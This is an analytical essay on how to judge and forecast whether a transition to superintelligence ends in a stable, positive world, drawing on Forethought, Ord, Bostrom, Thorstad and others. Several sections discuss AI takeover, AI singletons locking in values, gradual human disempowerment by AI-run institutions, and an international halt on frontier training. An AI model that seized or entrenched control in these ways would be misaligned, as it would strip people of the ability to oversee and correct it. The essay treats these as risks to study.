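Isaac Grosof, commenting on the essay, made the opposite objection. Grosof would count a future as Singularia if any beings in it had interesting, joyful lives, whether or not they were human. A future in which AIs replaced humanity and then flourished would be Paperclipalypse by Aaronson and Barak's description but Singularia by Grosof's. Aaronson and Barak also accept that two people could disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, just as some people now emphasize the billions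 who have escaped poverty and others emphasize the inequality that remains.

### The argument of *Better Futures*

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse have developed the potential standard furthest, in a series of essays published by the research organization Forethought. They argue that humanity could survive and become rich and free, yet achieve only a small part of its potential.

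Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) rates futures on a scale where near-term extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Values in between are defined by gambles, so a future is worth 0.1 if it is as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The paper calls a future above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 a "eutopia".

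The first premise is that only a narrow range of possible futures would be mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free and at peace, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. This world could still lose most of its potential value through one mistake that its inhabitants never notice. Its population might be far too small, or its inhabitants might misunderstand what makes a life go well or waste the resources of other star systems.

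One mistake can do great damage if the value of the future is the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, each scored from 0 to 1. A future with four perfect scores and one score of 0.1 has an average score of 0.82 but a value of 0.1. Five equal scores would each have to be about 0.87 to give a value of 0.5. If the scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the average value of the future is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03.

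MacAskill and Moorhouse also examine the main ways of measuring value. If value rises in proportion to the resources put to good use, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value humanity could achieve, because humanity could affect some 20 billion galaxies. If the total value of the universe has an upper limit, humanity's contribution is probably such a small part of that total that it would still be roughly proportional to resources.

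The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose one star system of good things gets halfway to the upper limit, and bad things count separately on a matching scale. A civilization spread over 10²² stars would then fail to be mostly great if one part in 10²² of it was bad, which amounts to one star system of bad things. A wide range of futures would count as mostly great only if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this implausible, partly because a tiny change in the balance could then move a future from as bad as extinction to nearly ideal.

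The second premise is that people are unlikely to aim for such a narrow target. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that most people will come to share the right values and act on them. A more promising route is for a minority who care about the good to trade with everyone else, but threats and extortion could destroy what they gain.

If both premises are true, surviving futures will on average be worth much less than 1. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century (*S*) and the future has an average value of 0.1 if it does (*F*). "Surviving" here means avoiding any future of almost no value, so a takeover by AIs with worthless goals counts as not surviving even if nobody dies. The expected value of the future is *S* × *F*, or 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would add (1 − *S*)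 × *F* = 0.02, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add *S* × (1 − *F*) = 0.72, 36 times as much.

The 0.1 is an average value, not a probability. If every surviving future were worth exactly 0.1, a mostly great future would be impossible. If one surviving future in twenty were worth 1 and the others about 0.05, the average would be the same, but an 80% chance of survival would give a 4% chance of a mostly great future. In either case, if superintelligence were certain to arrive, a forecaster who required only that life be better than today could put the chance of a positive transition near 80%.

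### Objections and replies

Much of the argument in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) depends on how we judge gambles between futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their own intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken. A reader who trusts the intuition more than the theories against it can instead conclude that a common-sense utopia is worth well over 0.1, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1. That reader might expect the same events as MacAskill and Moorhouse but think a mostly great future has a good chance, when they think it has almost none.

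Accounting for uncertainty about ethics does not settle whether a common-sense utopia is mostly great. In an example from Forethought, three ethical theories are equally likely, and the utopia's value is 0.8 under two of them and 0.0001 under the third. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this average assumes the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally under every theory. They think it probably matters more under the third theory, which sets no upper limit on value, and this would lower the average.

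Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run future, raised a different problem in the discussion of their summary. If value is a product of very many factors, people who fix one will still get others wrong, and the product will stay close to zero. The future then looks more polarized, with most of the expected value in a few very successful worlds where things reliably go right, for instance because people reason and bargain better. MacAskill replied that five factors might be manageable even if a hundred would not be, and agreed that worlds where people converge on good values matter most.

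Other critics put the chance of survival well below 80%. One, replying to MacAskill (2025) in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, argued that almost everyone who studies AI alignment closely puts the risk of disaster far above 10%. MacAskill answered that improving surviving futures offers the larger possible gain whenever *S* is greater than *F*. With *F* at 0.1, the risk of not surviving only has to be below 90%. The formulas support this, but they compare complete solutions to the two problems and don't show which is easier to make progress on. MacAskill considers that the weakest point in the case for working on better futures.

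In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader suggested that society might do better to improve steadily than to aim for a tiny target and probably miss. Moorhouse hoped that both approaches would lead to similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. He also conceded that measuring everything against the best feasible future can make a wonderful world seem barren, though the joy and freedom in a common-sense utopia would be real even if it scored close to zero on that scale.

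### Four hard cases

The standards conflict most clearly in futures that combine something people want with something they fear.

| Future | Survival | Improvement | Approval | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity under a permanent dictatorship | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Probably not |
| Humans replaced by successors they chose | No | Disputed | Probably | Disputed |
| Contented people with no control | Yes | Probably | Yes | Disputed |
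| Humans thrive while digital minds suffer | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No |

Whether a rich dictatorship improves on today depends on how much wealth can make up for lost freedom. Its citizens' approval would be weak evidence, because a ruler who controls schools and news can produce it. The potential standard seems to rule out a dictatorship, since nobody could correct the ruler's mistakes. Yet MacAskill points out that a single decision-maker would tend to get many things right together or wrong together, which raises the average value if value is the product of several factors. In the example with five factors, the average value rises from 1/32 when the scores are independent to 1/6 when they are always equal, even though each score still averages one half. MacAskill feels torn about this and still leans towards liberal, decentralized societies.

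If people freely chose to have no children and left the world to AI successors, Metaculus would count this as human extinction. Forethought would not if the successors were morally valuable, and Yudkowsky might call the outcome okay if no one now alive were harmed. Moorhouse distinguishes the "humanity forever" view that a great future must remain recognizably human from the "worthy successor" view that it must be radically different. Some people go further and don't require humans' consent. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, has said he would side with invading aliens if they would be happier on Earth than humans could be.

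A world of contented people without control passes the approval test, perhaps too easily. People, or the AIs that govern them, could engineer preferences so that everyone was satisfied with a mediocre life. A question writer could count only the approval people would give if they were well informed and nobody had altered their preferences. Somebody would then have to work out what those people would have thought, which is close to the problem with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. The potential standard doesn't settle the case either. The contented world might be excellent if only pleasant experience matters, but it could have lost most of its value if autonomy and achievement matter too.

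Whether a future with suffering digital minds counts as positive depends on whose lives count. MacAskill expects that digital beings could eventually outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one in the solar system alone. If their suffering counts even slightly, it could outweigh everything good in human lives. Whose lives count also affects the baseline for judging improvement. Forethought argues that factory farming may already cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Protecting digital minds by giving them full voting rights could leave humans a small minority with little control over their own future. A forecaster who requires both human control and good treatment of digital minds may therefore count far fewer futures as positive than one who requires only one of these.

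## What counts as a stable state

A forecaster who has chosen a standard for a positive outcome must also decide how long the outcome has to last. A state is stable only if the chance of leaving it is low and stays low. Even a civilization with only a 0.1% chance of collapse each year will more likely than not collapse within 700 years.

A stable state can be bad, and extinction is the most stable state. In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his book, Toby Ord warns that humanity's own economic or political systems could also lock it into a dystopian future. By contrast, many people live well in the present world, but it is far from stable if Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 existential risk this century is right.

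Whether a state has ended also depends on how people describe it. A democracy can change its government every four years and remain a democracy for centuries. A definition of a stable, positive world should therefore specify which features have to persist. It should also count only changes for the worse as leaving the state; otherwise a civilization that kept improving would count as unstable.

### Existential security and the long reflection

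*What is existential security* quotes Ord's book, which describes existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". To get there, people have to survive the immediate dangers, which Ord compares to fighting the latest fire, and build institutions and habits that keep later dangers from becoming serious. They don't need to foresee every danger, as long as they reliably deal with new ones as they appear.

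A permanent tyranny does not qualify as existential security, because it is already an existential catastrophe. But a world can have existential security without being good. Ord treats existential security as the first of three phases. In the second, the long reflection, humanity works out what kind of future would be best, and in the third it sets about achieving its potential. A society in the long reflection could still have plenty of poverty and injustice.

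Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether a world in the long reflection has made a positive transition. It meets the survival standard, but nobody can yet tell whether it meets the potential standard, because people might choose badly at the end. Ord would let future generations decide whether humanity should become something very different, and accepts that a catastrophic choice would be a further existential risk. A friendly superintelligence might shorten the reflection from centuries to a few years by helping people think, so the irreversible choices would come soon after the transition.

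### How small risks add up

If the risk of leaving a state is *r* per century, the chance of staying in it for *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 10% per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The table compares constant risks with risks that shrink by a tenth every century (for example, 10%, then 9%, then 8.1%).

| Risk per century | Survives to 2300 | Survives 10 centuries | Survives 100 centuries | Survives for ever |
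|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, constant | 75% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 1%, constant | 97% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 10%, shrinking by a tenth | 77% | 51% | 36% | 36% |
| 1%, shrinking by a tenth | 98% | 94% | 90% | 90% |

The last row is Ord's own example. Under any constant risk, the chance of survival eventually becomes negligible, so permanent safety requires the risk to fall towards zero, and to fall fast enough that the sum of all the risks is finite. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first century, 10%/2 in the second, 10%/3 in the third, and so on. The risk approaches zero, but the sum grows without limit, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero. The chance of survival falls slowly, though, and is still about 47% after 1,000 centuries.

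A very low constant risk would be enough if the future has an end. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to about 1% over the trillion years until the last stars die. Ord thinks people could keep reducing the risk because a good institution protects later centuries as well as its own, so the effort need not keep growing, and because the supply of new technological dangers may run out.

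An end date of 2300 is far less demanding. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2050 and creates a good world with a 10% chance of collapse per century. That world has a 77% chance of still existing in 2300, but only a 27% chance of still existing in 3300. Someone who judges question 4118 only by the world's condition on the closing date could answer 77% in this scenario. Someone who requires a stable state would answer close to zero, because the risk never falls. Judging only the closing date also favours late arrivals. If superintelligence created the same world in 2290, that world would have a 99% chance of lasting until 2300.

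### Singletons and technological maturity

One proposed route to lasting safety is to put a single authority in charge. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its territory, such as taxation. The definition covers a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligence, and a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else.

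A singleton could solve problems that independent powers cannot. Two states might both prefer that nobody build a certain weapon, yet each build it for fear that the other will. Neither has to race if one authority governs both. But a failure at the top affects everyone. A badly run country today may lose people to better-run ones, copy its neighbours' reforms, or fall behind and change course, but a bad singleton has no neighbours to compete with or copy. Bostrom thinks that life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He adds that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make one "perpetually stable", which applies to bad singletons as well as good ones.

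Another possible source of safety is technological maturity, Bostrom's term for a condition in which humanity has nearly every physically feasible capability. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* extends this model by letting one technology change the danger from another. It assumes that maturity itself is stable, even if the path to it is dangerous, because no black balls would be left to draw.

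A mature civilization would face no danger from new inventions, but it would know how to build every possible weapon, and somebody could still use one. If the chance of a fatal war were 0.1% per century, the civilization would last 100,000 years on average, which is a long time in human history but very short compared with the lifetime of a star. It would therefore also need something, such as a singleton, to control the inventions it already has.

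### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high today also expect a very long future. They can hold both views if humanity is in a "time of perils", an idea usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The claim has four parts:

1. Existential risk is high now, mainly because of new technology.
2. The dangerous period will be short, at most a few centuries.
3. If humanity survives it, the risk will drop to a very low level.
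4. The risk will then stay there.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a simple model to show how much depends on the length of the dangerous period. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity's chance of getting through is 64% if the period lasts two centuries, 33% if it lasts five, and 11% if it lasts ten. The risk afterwards matters just as much. Extending his model gives the chance that humanity gets through and then survives another 1,000 centuries.

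| Length of the dangerous period | 1% risk per century afterwards | 0.1% afterwards | 0.01% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | under 0.01% | 24% | 58% |
| 5 centuries | under 0.01% | 12% | 30% |
| 10 centuries | under 0.01% | 4% | 10% |

Cutting the risk from 20% to 1% would be an extraordinary achievement but would barely help over that span. Thorstad calculates that reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 extra centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries before the risk falls to 0.1%, but less than half a century if the danger lasts twenty centuries.

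Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. He argues that if new technology made the world dangerous, more powerful technology should make it more dangerous unless people learn to manage it. He examines three reasons to think they will.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how this would reduce risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Greater unity among nations could help a lot, but far less than the argument requires. A government that represents a twentieth of humanity neglects the rest, so a world government would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. More patient institutions would also help, but voters might reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

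Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic reason. In his growth model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people become richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose, so they move resources into safety. Under suitable conditions, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils. His main objection is that the dangers people worry about most, such as engineered pandemics and rogue AI, come from technology, not consumption. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, but countries prefer to let others pay for global safety. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum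 version of Thorstad's argument, suggests that the model really depends on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast enough, but had not checked this. If so, the dispute is about how productive safety research will be, and there is little historical evidence either way.

The remaining reason is that humanity will spread into space. Settlements on several planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only about 1 in 10,000. A colony on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safe from one another, but humanity won't have them for millennia, so they can't make the dangerous period short.

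Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the danger, for example by putting civilization under one authority that can manage existential risks, because it raises too many questions for a single paper. For a forecast about superintelligence, this possibility is the most important reply. The dangerous period could be short because the transition to superintelligence might take years instead of centuries. The risk could fall so far because a superintelligence could watch for dangerous technologies and respond much faster than any human institution.

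On this view, one very dangerous decade could be better than many moderately dangerous centuries. Suppose the transition carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and the risk afterwards is 0.01% per century. The chance of surviving the transition and the next 1,000 centuries is then 0.7 × 0.905, or about 63%. If humanity instead faces a 20% risk in each of ten centuries, followed by the same low risk, the chance is about 10%.

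The reply is plausible only if the AI has good goals and enough power to enforce safety, and keeps both. With many competing AIs, the coordination problems that Bostrom describes would remain, and AI might also compress centuries of dangerous invention into a few years. Superintelligence makes a quick end to the time of perils more plausible than the other three reasons Thorstad considers, but someone still has to explain why the new order would last.

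### Could advanced AI make institutions last?

Lock-in is the fixing of values, institutions or rulers for a very long time. *What is lock-in* lists one definition that covers any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel uses a narrower definition, in which values are locked in if an AI singleton holds them and they don't change. A singleton whose values drifted would keep its power without locking in any particular way of life.

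In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make extremely durable institutions feasible, because it could remove most of the reasons that institutions fail today. Leaders die and their successors want different things, officials disobey, rivals invade, and each generation understands the founders' aims a little differently.

The first step is to preserve the institution's aims. A digital record can last almost indefinitely if machines keep many copies and correct them against one another. Suppose each copy of a single bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a given year. With 25 copies and a majority vote every year, an error survives only if at least 13 copies flip in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 5 in 10²⁰ per year. The record could include AI systems that understand the aims in detail,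 which later decision-makers could consult about cases the founders never considered.

The institution then needs a loyal workforce. AI systems don't have to age, and the institution could replace a faulty one with an earlier copy and have the systems check each other's behaviour. Finally, it has to defend itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to resist attack. Natural disasters would not stop it if it were spread over enough places.

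The argument is about what would be possible, and does not show that anyone would choose to build such an institution or that its aims would be good. It also assumes that people can reliably set AI systems' goals, and its calculation about copies covers only independent accidents. The vote would not correct a flaw in the original design, which every copy would share, or changes made by an intruder who could rewrite all the copies. Holden Karnofsky, whose "most important century" essays relied on lock-in, admits in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* partly fills that gap, but no institution has yet tested its argument.

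People could lock in a few protections, such as a ban on slavery and a right to change the government, and leave everything else open. This would be compatible with Ord's long reflection. But a dictator could use the same technology to lock in personal rule, so the argument raises the probability of a stable world much more clearly than the probability of a stable, positive one.

### How a good transition could erode

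A world that nobody deliberately locks in could get worse without any single disaster. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. Voters and consumers influence these systems on purpose, but people also have influence without trying to use it, because firms need workers, governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who will obey.

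AI could remove that dependence. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI does most of the work, people lose their main source of income and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces. Governments could then fund themselves by taxing AI companies, much as some oil states fund themselves from oil and largely ignore their citizens. With automated police and armies, they would also have less reason to fear a revolt. A company or country that kept people in charge out of principle would tend to lose to competitors that did not.

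Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people are rich and comfortable, crime is low and elections continue, but AI systems make the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot get even basic necessities, because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy or because the economy no longer maintains the supply chains they need. An observer who judged the transition during the comfortable stage might call it a success.

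Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one part of society to correct another only moves the problem. If governments taxed AI profits and shared the money out, for example, citizens living on those payments would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Harmful influence can also spread from one part of society to another, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape laws and culture. People could lose influence in these ways without any AI plotting against them, because companies, governments and individuals could bring it about by each following their own incentives.

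Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its wealth. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040.

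*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption in such scenarios that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. AI development needs chip factories, power grids, investment and political support, and a society in serious disorder might not be able to supply them. This objection is stronger against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment, where people live comfortably and the institutions that support AI work better than ever.

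Aligned superintelligence could warn people about the loss of control, but its advice would help prevent that loss only if it led to rules that everyone obeyed. Otherwise, a person with an excellent adviser could still lose out to competitors who don't wait for human approval. Getting everyone to obey such rules is the coordination problem that a singleton is meant to solve. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. They think that intervention is still possible, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

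Both arguments can be correct. Advanced AI could make it possible to preserve human control for millions of years, but competition could make people give up that control before they have secured it. The loss of control could then also be lasting, with no human able to reverse it.

### Four candidates for a stable state

Rule by a single benevolent AI is arguably the most stable arrangement. The AI would face no rivals, and if *AGI and Lock-in* is right, it could keep its goals indefinitely. But it would also keep any mistakes in those goals. Its designers could let people dismiss it, but that would make the world less stable, because a demagogue might persuade people to do so. Someone who thinks a positive world must leave people in control may have to accept a higher chance that such a world won't last.

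A balance among many AIs would keep power divided, so one bad agent could not ruin everything. But such a balance lasts only while no member can win by attacking and none grows much faster than the rest. A new weapon could upset it, and competition could displace people even if the AIs never fought. It would be far more secure if the AIs could make self-enforcing agreements. A world governed by such agreements might count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition.

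An international halt would try to make the world safe by preventing the creation of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes one. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the training of any AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 had used. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. Inspectors would monitor every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

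Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They believe it would have worked technically if governments had adopted it at once, but say that better methods could undermine it and that the political will does not yet exist. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every two years, then after twenty years a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as a run 1,024 times larger would have at the start. The research restrictions are meant to slow this progress, but inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than chips.

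An enforced halt could therefore be a good temporary arrangement, and a civilization might conduct part of its long reflection during it. It would be a stable state only if the coalition could keep enforcing it against every later government and company, whatever new discoveries were made. Even then, it would not fit the title of question 4118, which requires a world with superintelligence.

The hardest case to judge is a world that has fifty good years from 2040 and then a war in 2090. Most people would sensibly conclude that the risk had been higher than it looked, but the war would not prove that the world had been unstable. A world with a risk of only 1% per century still has about a 0.5% chance of ending within fifty years, so this one could have been stable and very unlucky. A question writer can avoid this argument by requiring the good state to last for a stated period, but then a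 fragile world could last that long and count as stable.

### When could an observer declare the state reached?

A record of peace is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Suppose an observer thinks the new world is equally likely to be safe, with a 1% risk of collapse per century, or fragile, with a 50% risk. Fifty years without a collapse would raise the probability that it is safe only from 50% to about 58%, because a fragile world would probably last that long too. A collapse within those fifty years would lower the probability to about 2%.

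The observer would need about 430 good years to become 95% confident. For the observer to be that confident by 2300, the good years would have had to begin in about 1870. If the fragile world instead had a 10% risk per century, the wait would be about 3,100 years. No observer could declare a stable state by 2300 from its record alone, so the evidence has to come from how the world works.

Such an observer would look for ways the state could end. They would ask whether any person, company or AI could still seize power, whether the institutions would notice and correct a mistake in their own aims, and whether the people in charge have reasons to keep protecting the rest of the population once they no longer need it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence through the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the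 complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. They don't yet know what levels would be dangerous, or how to distinguish AI that helps people make decisions from AI that replaces them.

Even a careful observer might not notice when the world reaches a stable state. Bostrom points out that a superintelligent singleton could act only to enforce a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life. People could live for generations without knowing whether their world was already secure or already beyond their control.

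## The order of events and how it enters the probability

A positive transition depends on the order of events, so their dates matter. Humanity has to build superintelligence before an existential catastrophe, and the world that follows has to settle into a good state before it settles into a bad one. However, an observer could miss the start of a stable state, and the arrival of superintelligence may be almost as hard to date.

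### From human-level AI to superintelligence

People use "human-level AI" for several different thresholds. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses AGI to mean AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. AI Impacts' surveys use a more demanding threshold, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* contrasts this kind of standard with transformative AI, which could change the world while people still did some tasks.

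Superintelligence could arrive before HLMI. An AI system might outthink every scientist while robots that can do plumbing still cost more than human plumbers. HLMI could also come first, if machines became slightly better and cheaper than people at every job without far exceeding anyone. A survey date for HLMI is therefore a poor substitute for a date for superintelligence. Survey dates also depend on the wording of the question, since researchers give much later answers when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

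The thresholds for superintelligence vary too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets the threshold at AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues compare the AI with organizations instead of individuals. In virtually every field, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means outperforming 200,000 years of expert work within one year.

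| Threshold | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Match the median person on most cognitive tasks |
| AGI (Alexander) | Do 90% of knowledge-work jobs |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Do virtually all cognitive tasks much better than the best humans |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Outperform large organizations of experts in virtually every field |

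### Why "radically smarter" is hard to date

Genewein and colleagues think of intelligence as a continuum. They use a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. The scale has no built-in threshold between "smarter" and "radically smarter", so someone has to choose one.

AI is already superhuman at many tasks and still weak at others, so the date when it counts as superintelligent depends on how many exceptions "practically every field" allows. The human baseline also rises as people get better tools. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010.

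That makes the definition clearer, but nobody will ever run the test. Even with ordinary tests, the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Forecasters may be predicting the dates of different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things that "timelines" can refer to, including the creation of a system with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover. These could be years apart. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's record mixes them. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his November 2020 median as 2030, but that forecast was for the point of no return,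 while the earlier entries were for human-level AI.

The threshold used for superintelligence can change the order of events. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will clearly surpass the greatest human geniuses in nine out of ten fields four years after AGI. For AI that could produce a century's worth of new technology in one year, the median gap is ten years, with a 25% chance of more than fifty. Suppose AGI arrives in 2031, AI passes the genius threshold in 2035, an AI system kills everyone in 2038, and AI passes the century-a-year threshold in 2041. This is a failed transition after superintelligence arrived if we use the lower threshold, and a catastrophe before superintelligence if we use the higher one. The outcome counts as a no either way, but it enters a different part of the calculation.

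### The ways the answer can be no

A forecaster who counts only a stable, positive world by 2300 as success has to allow for five kinds of failure. The probabilities here are invented.

| What happens by 2300 | Probability |
|---|---|
| An existential catastrophe without AI, such as an engineered pandemic, comes before superintelligence | 5% |
| Superintelligence never arrives, though humanity avoids catastrophe | 7% |
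| AI causes an existential catastrophe (3% before superintelligence, 17% after) | 20% |
| Superintelligence arrives and the world settles into a bad state, such as a permanent human dictatorship | 10% |
| Superintelligence arrives but the world has not settled into any stable state | 8% |
| Superintelligence arrives and the world settles into a good state | 50% |

This forecaster's answer is 50%, but their p(doom) is 20%, or 30% if they attribute the dictatorship to AI. The rest of the probability of "no" comes from pandemics, slow technology, and the deadline arriving too soon. For example, a world that gets superintelligence in 2295 might be doing well in 2300, but nobody could say whether that would last. Calculating p(doom) by subtracting the forecast from 100% would count that world as doom.

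Real forecasts show the same gap. When 220 people had answered Metaculus's question about Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, they gave 19.9% to Singularia, the world with benevolent superintelligence. Of the remaining 80.1%, only 18.1 points went to Paperclipalypse, in which people die out. The largest share, 27.1%, went to Futurama, where AI remains a useful tool.

Alexander has a p(doom) of 20%, yet gives only a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it, and a 20% chance that it would also look like utopia to people today. If AI does not wipe out humanity, Alexander sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential, which adds 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percentage points, to the 20%. That leaves about 16% for futures that are neither ruined nor utopian. Subtracting the stricter utopia forecast from 100% would give a p(doom) of 80%, four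 times Alexander's own figure.

### Multiplying arrival by outcome

The order of events allows a forecaster to split the probability in two:

P(positive) = P(superintelligence arrives before any catastrophe) × P(good and stable, given that arrival).

In the imaginary forecast, superintelligence arrives in time in 85% of futures. The other 15% consists of 5% for other catastrophes, 7% for superintelligence not arriving and 3% for early AI catastrophes. A good, stable world follows in 50 of those 85 percentage points, or about 59% of the futures where superintelligence arrives in time, so its overall probability is 0.85 × 0.59, or about 50%.

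Someone who assumes that superintelligence is coming and considers only how it will go should give the conditional forecast, 59%. Metaculus users give 50% for Question 4118, which calls for an unconditional forecast. If half the forecasters make that assumption anyway, the two halves will post different numbers even if their beliefs are identical.

"Any catastrophe" must mean any existential catastrophe for the formula to match the question's title. If it also included disasters from which humanity recovers, the chance of arrival would be lower, and the product would be the probability of a narrower outcome, in which humanity gets there without a major disaster on the way.

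In late 2020, users of the online forum LessWrong posted probabilities that an existential catastrophe would happen before anyone built AGI. The combined forecast, from 100 responses, was about 12%. If that were right, the chance of reaching even AGI would be at most about 88%. But the 12% was probably too high. Toby Ord's estimates, published the same year, imply only about a 7% risk over a whole century from all existential risks other than unaligned AI. The LessWrong users were also a self-selected group who answered quickly, and at least one of them gave 1%.

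Forecasts of dates can also be conditional. Alexander's assume no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research. To remove such a condition, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is to fail and what happens if it does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a slowdown in AI development, and gives a certain AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

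### A race between end states

The formula shows the order in which events must happen, but not when they happen. A simple model adds timing by giving each possible end state its own yearly probability. Suppose the world is unsettled in 2026 and, each year it remains unsettled, has a 2% chance of entering a stable good state, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe and a 0.5% chance of entering a stable bad state. Once it enters any of these states, it stays there.

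The total rate is 3.5% per year. Whenever the world settles, the chance that it settles well is 2/3.5, or about 57%. The eventual shares for catastrophe and for a stable bad state are 1/3.5 and 0.5/3.5, or about 29% and 14%. With *g*, *c* and *b* for the rates of the good state, catastrophe and the bad state:

eventual share of good = *g* / (*g* + *c* + *b*)

share still unsettled after *t* years = e^(−(*g* + *c* + *b*)*t*).

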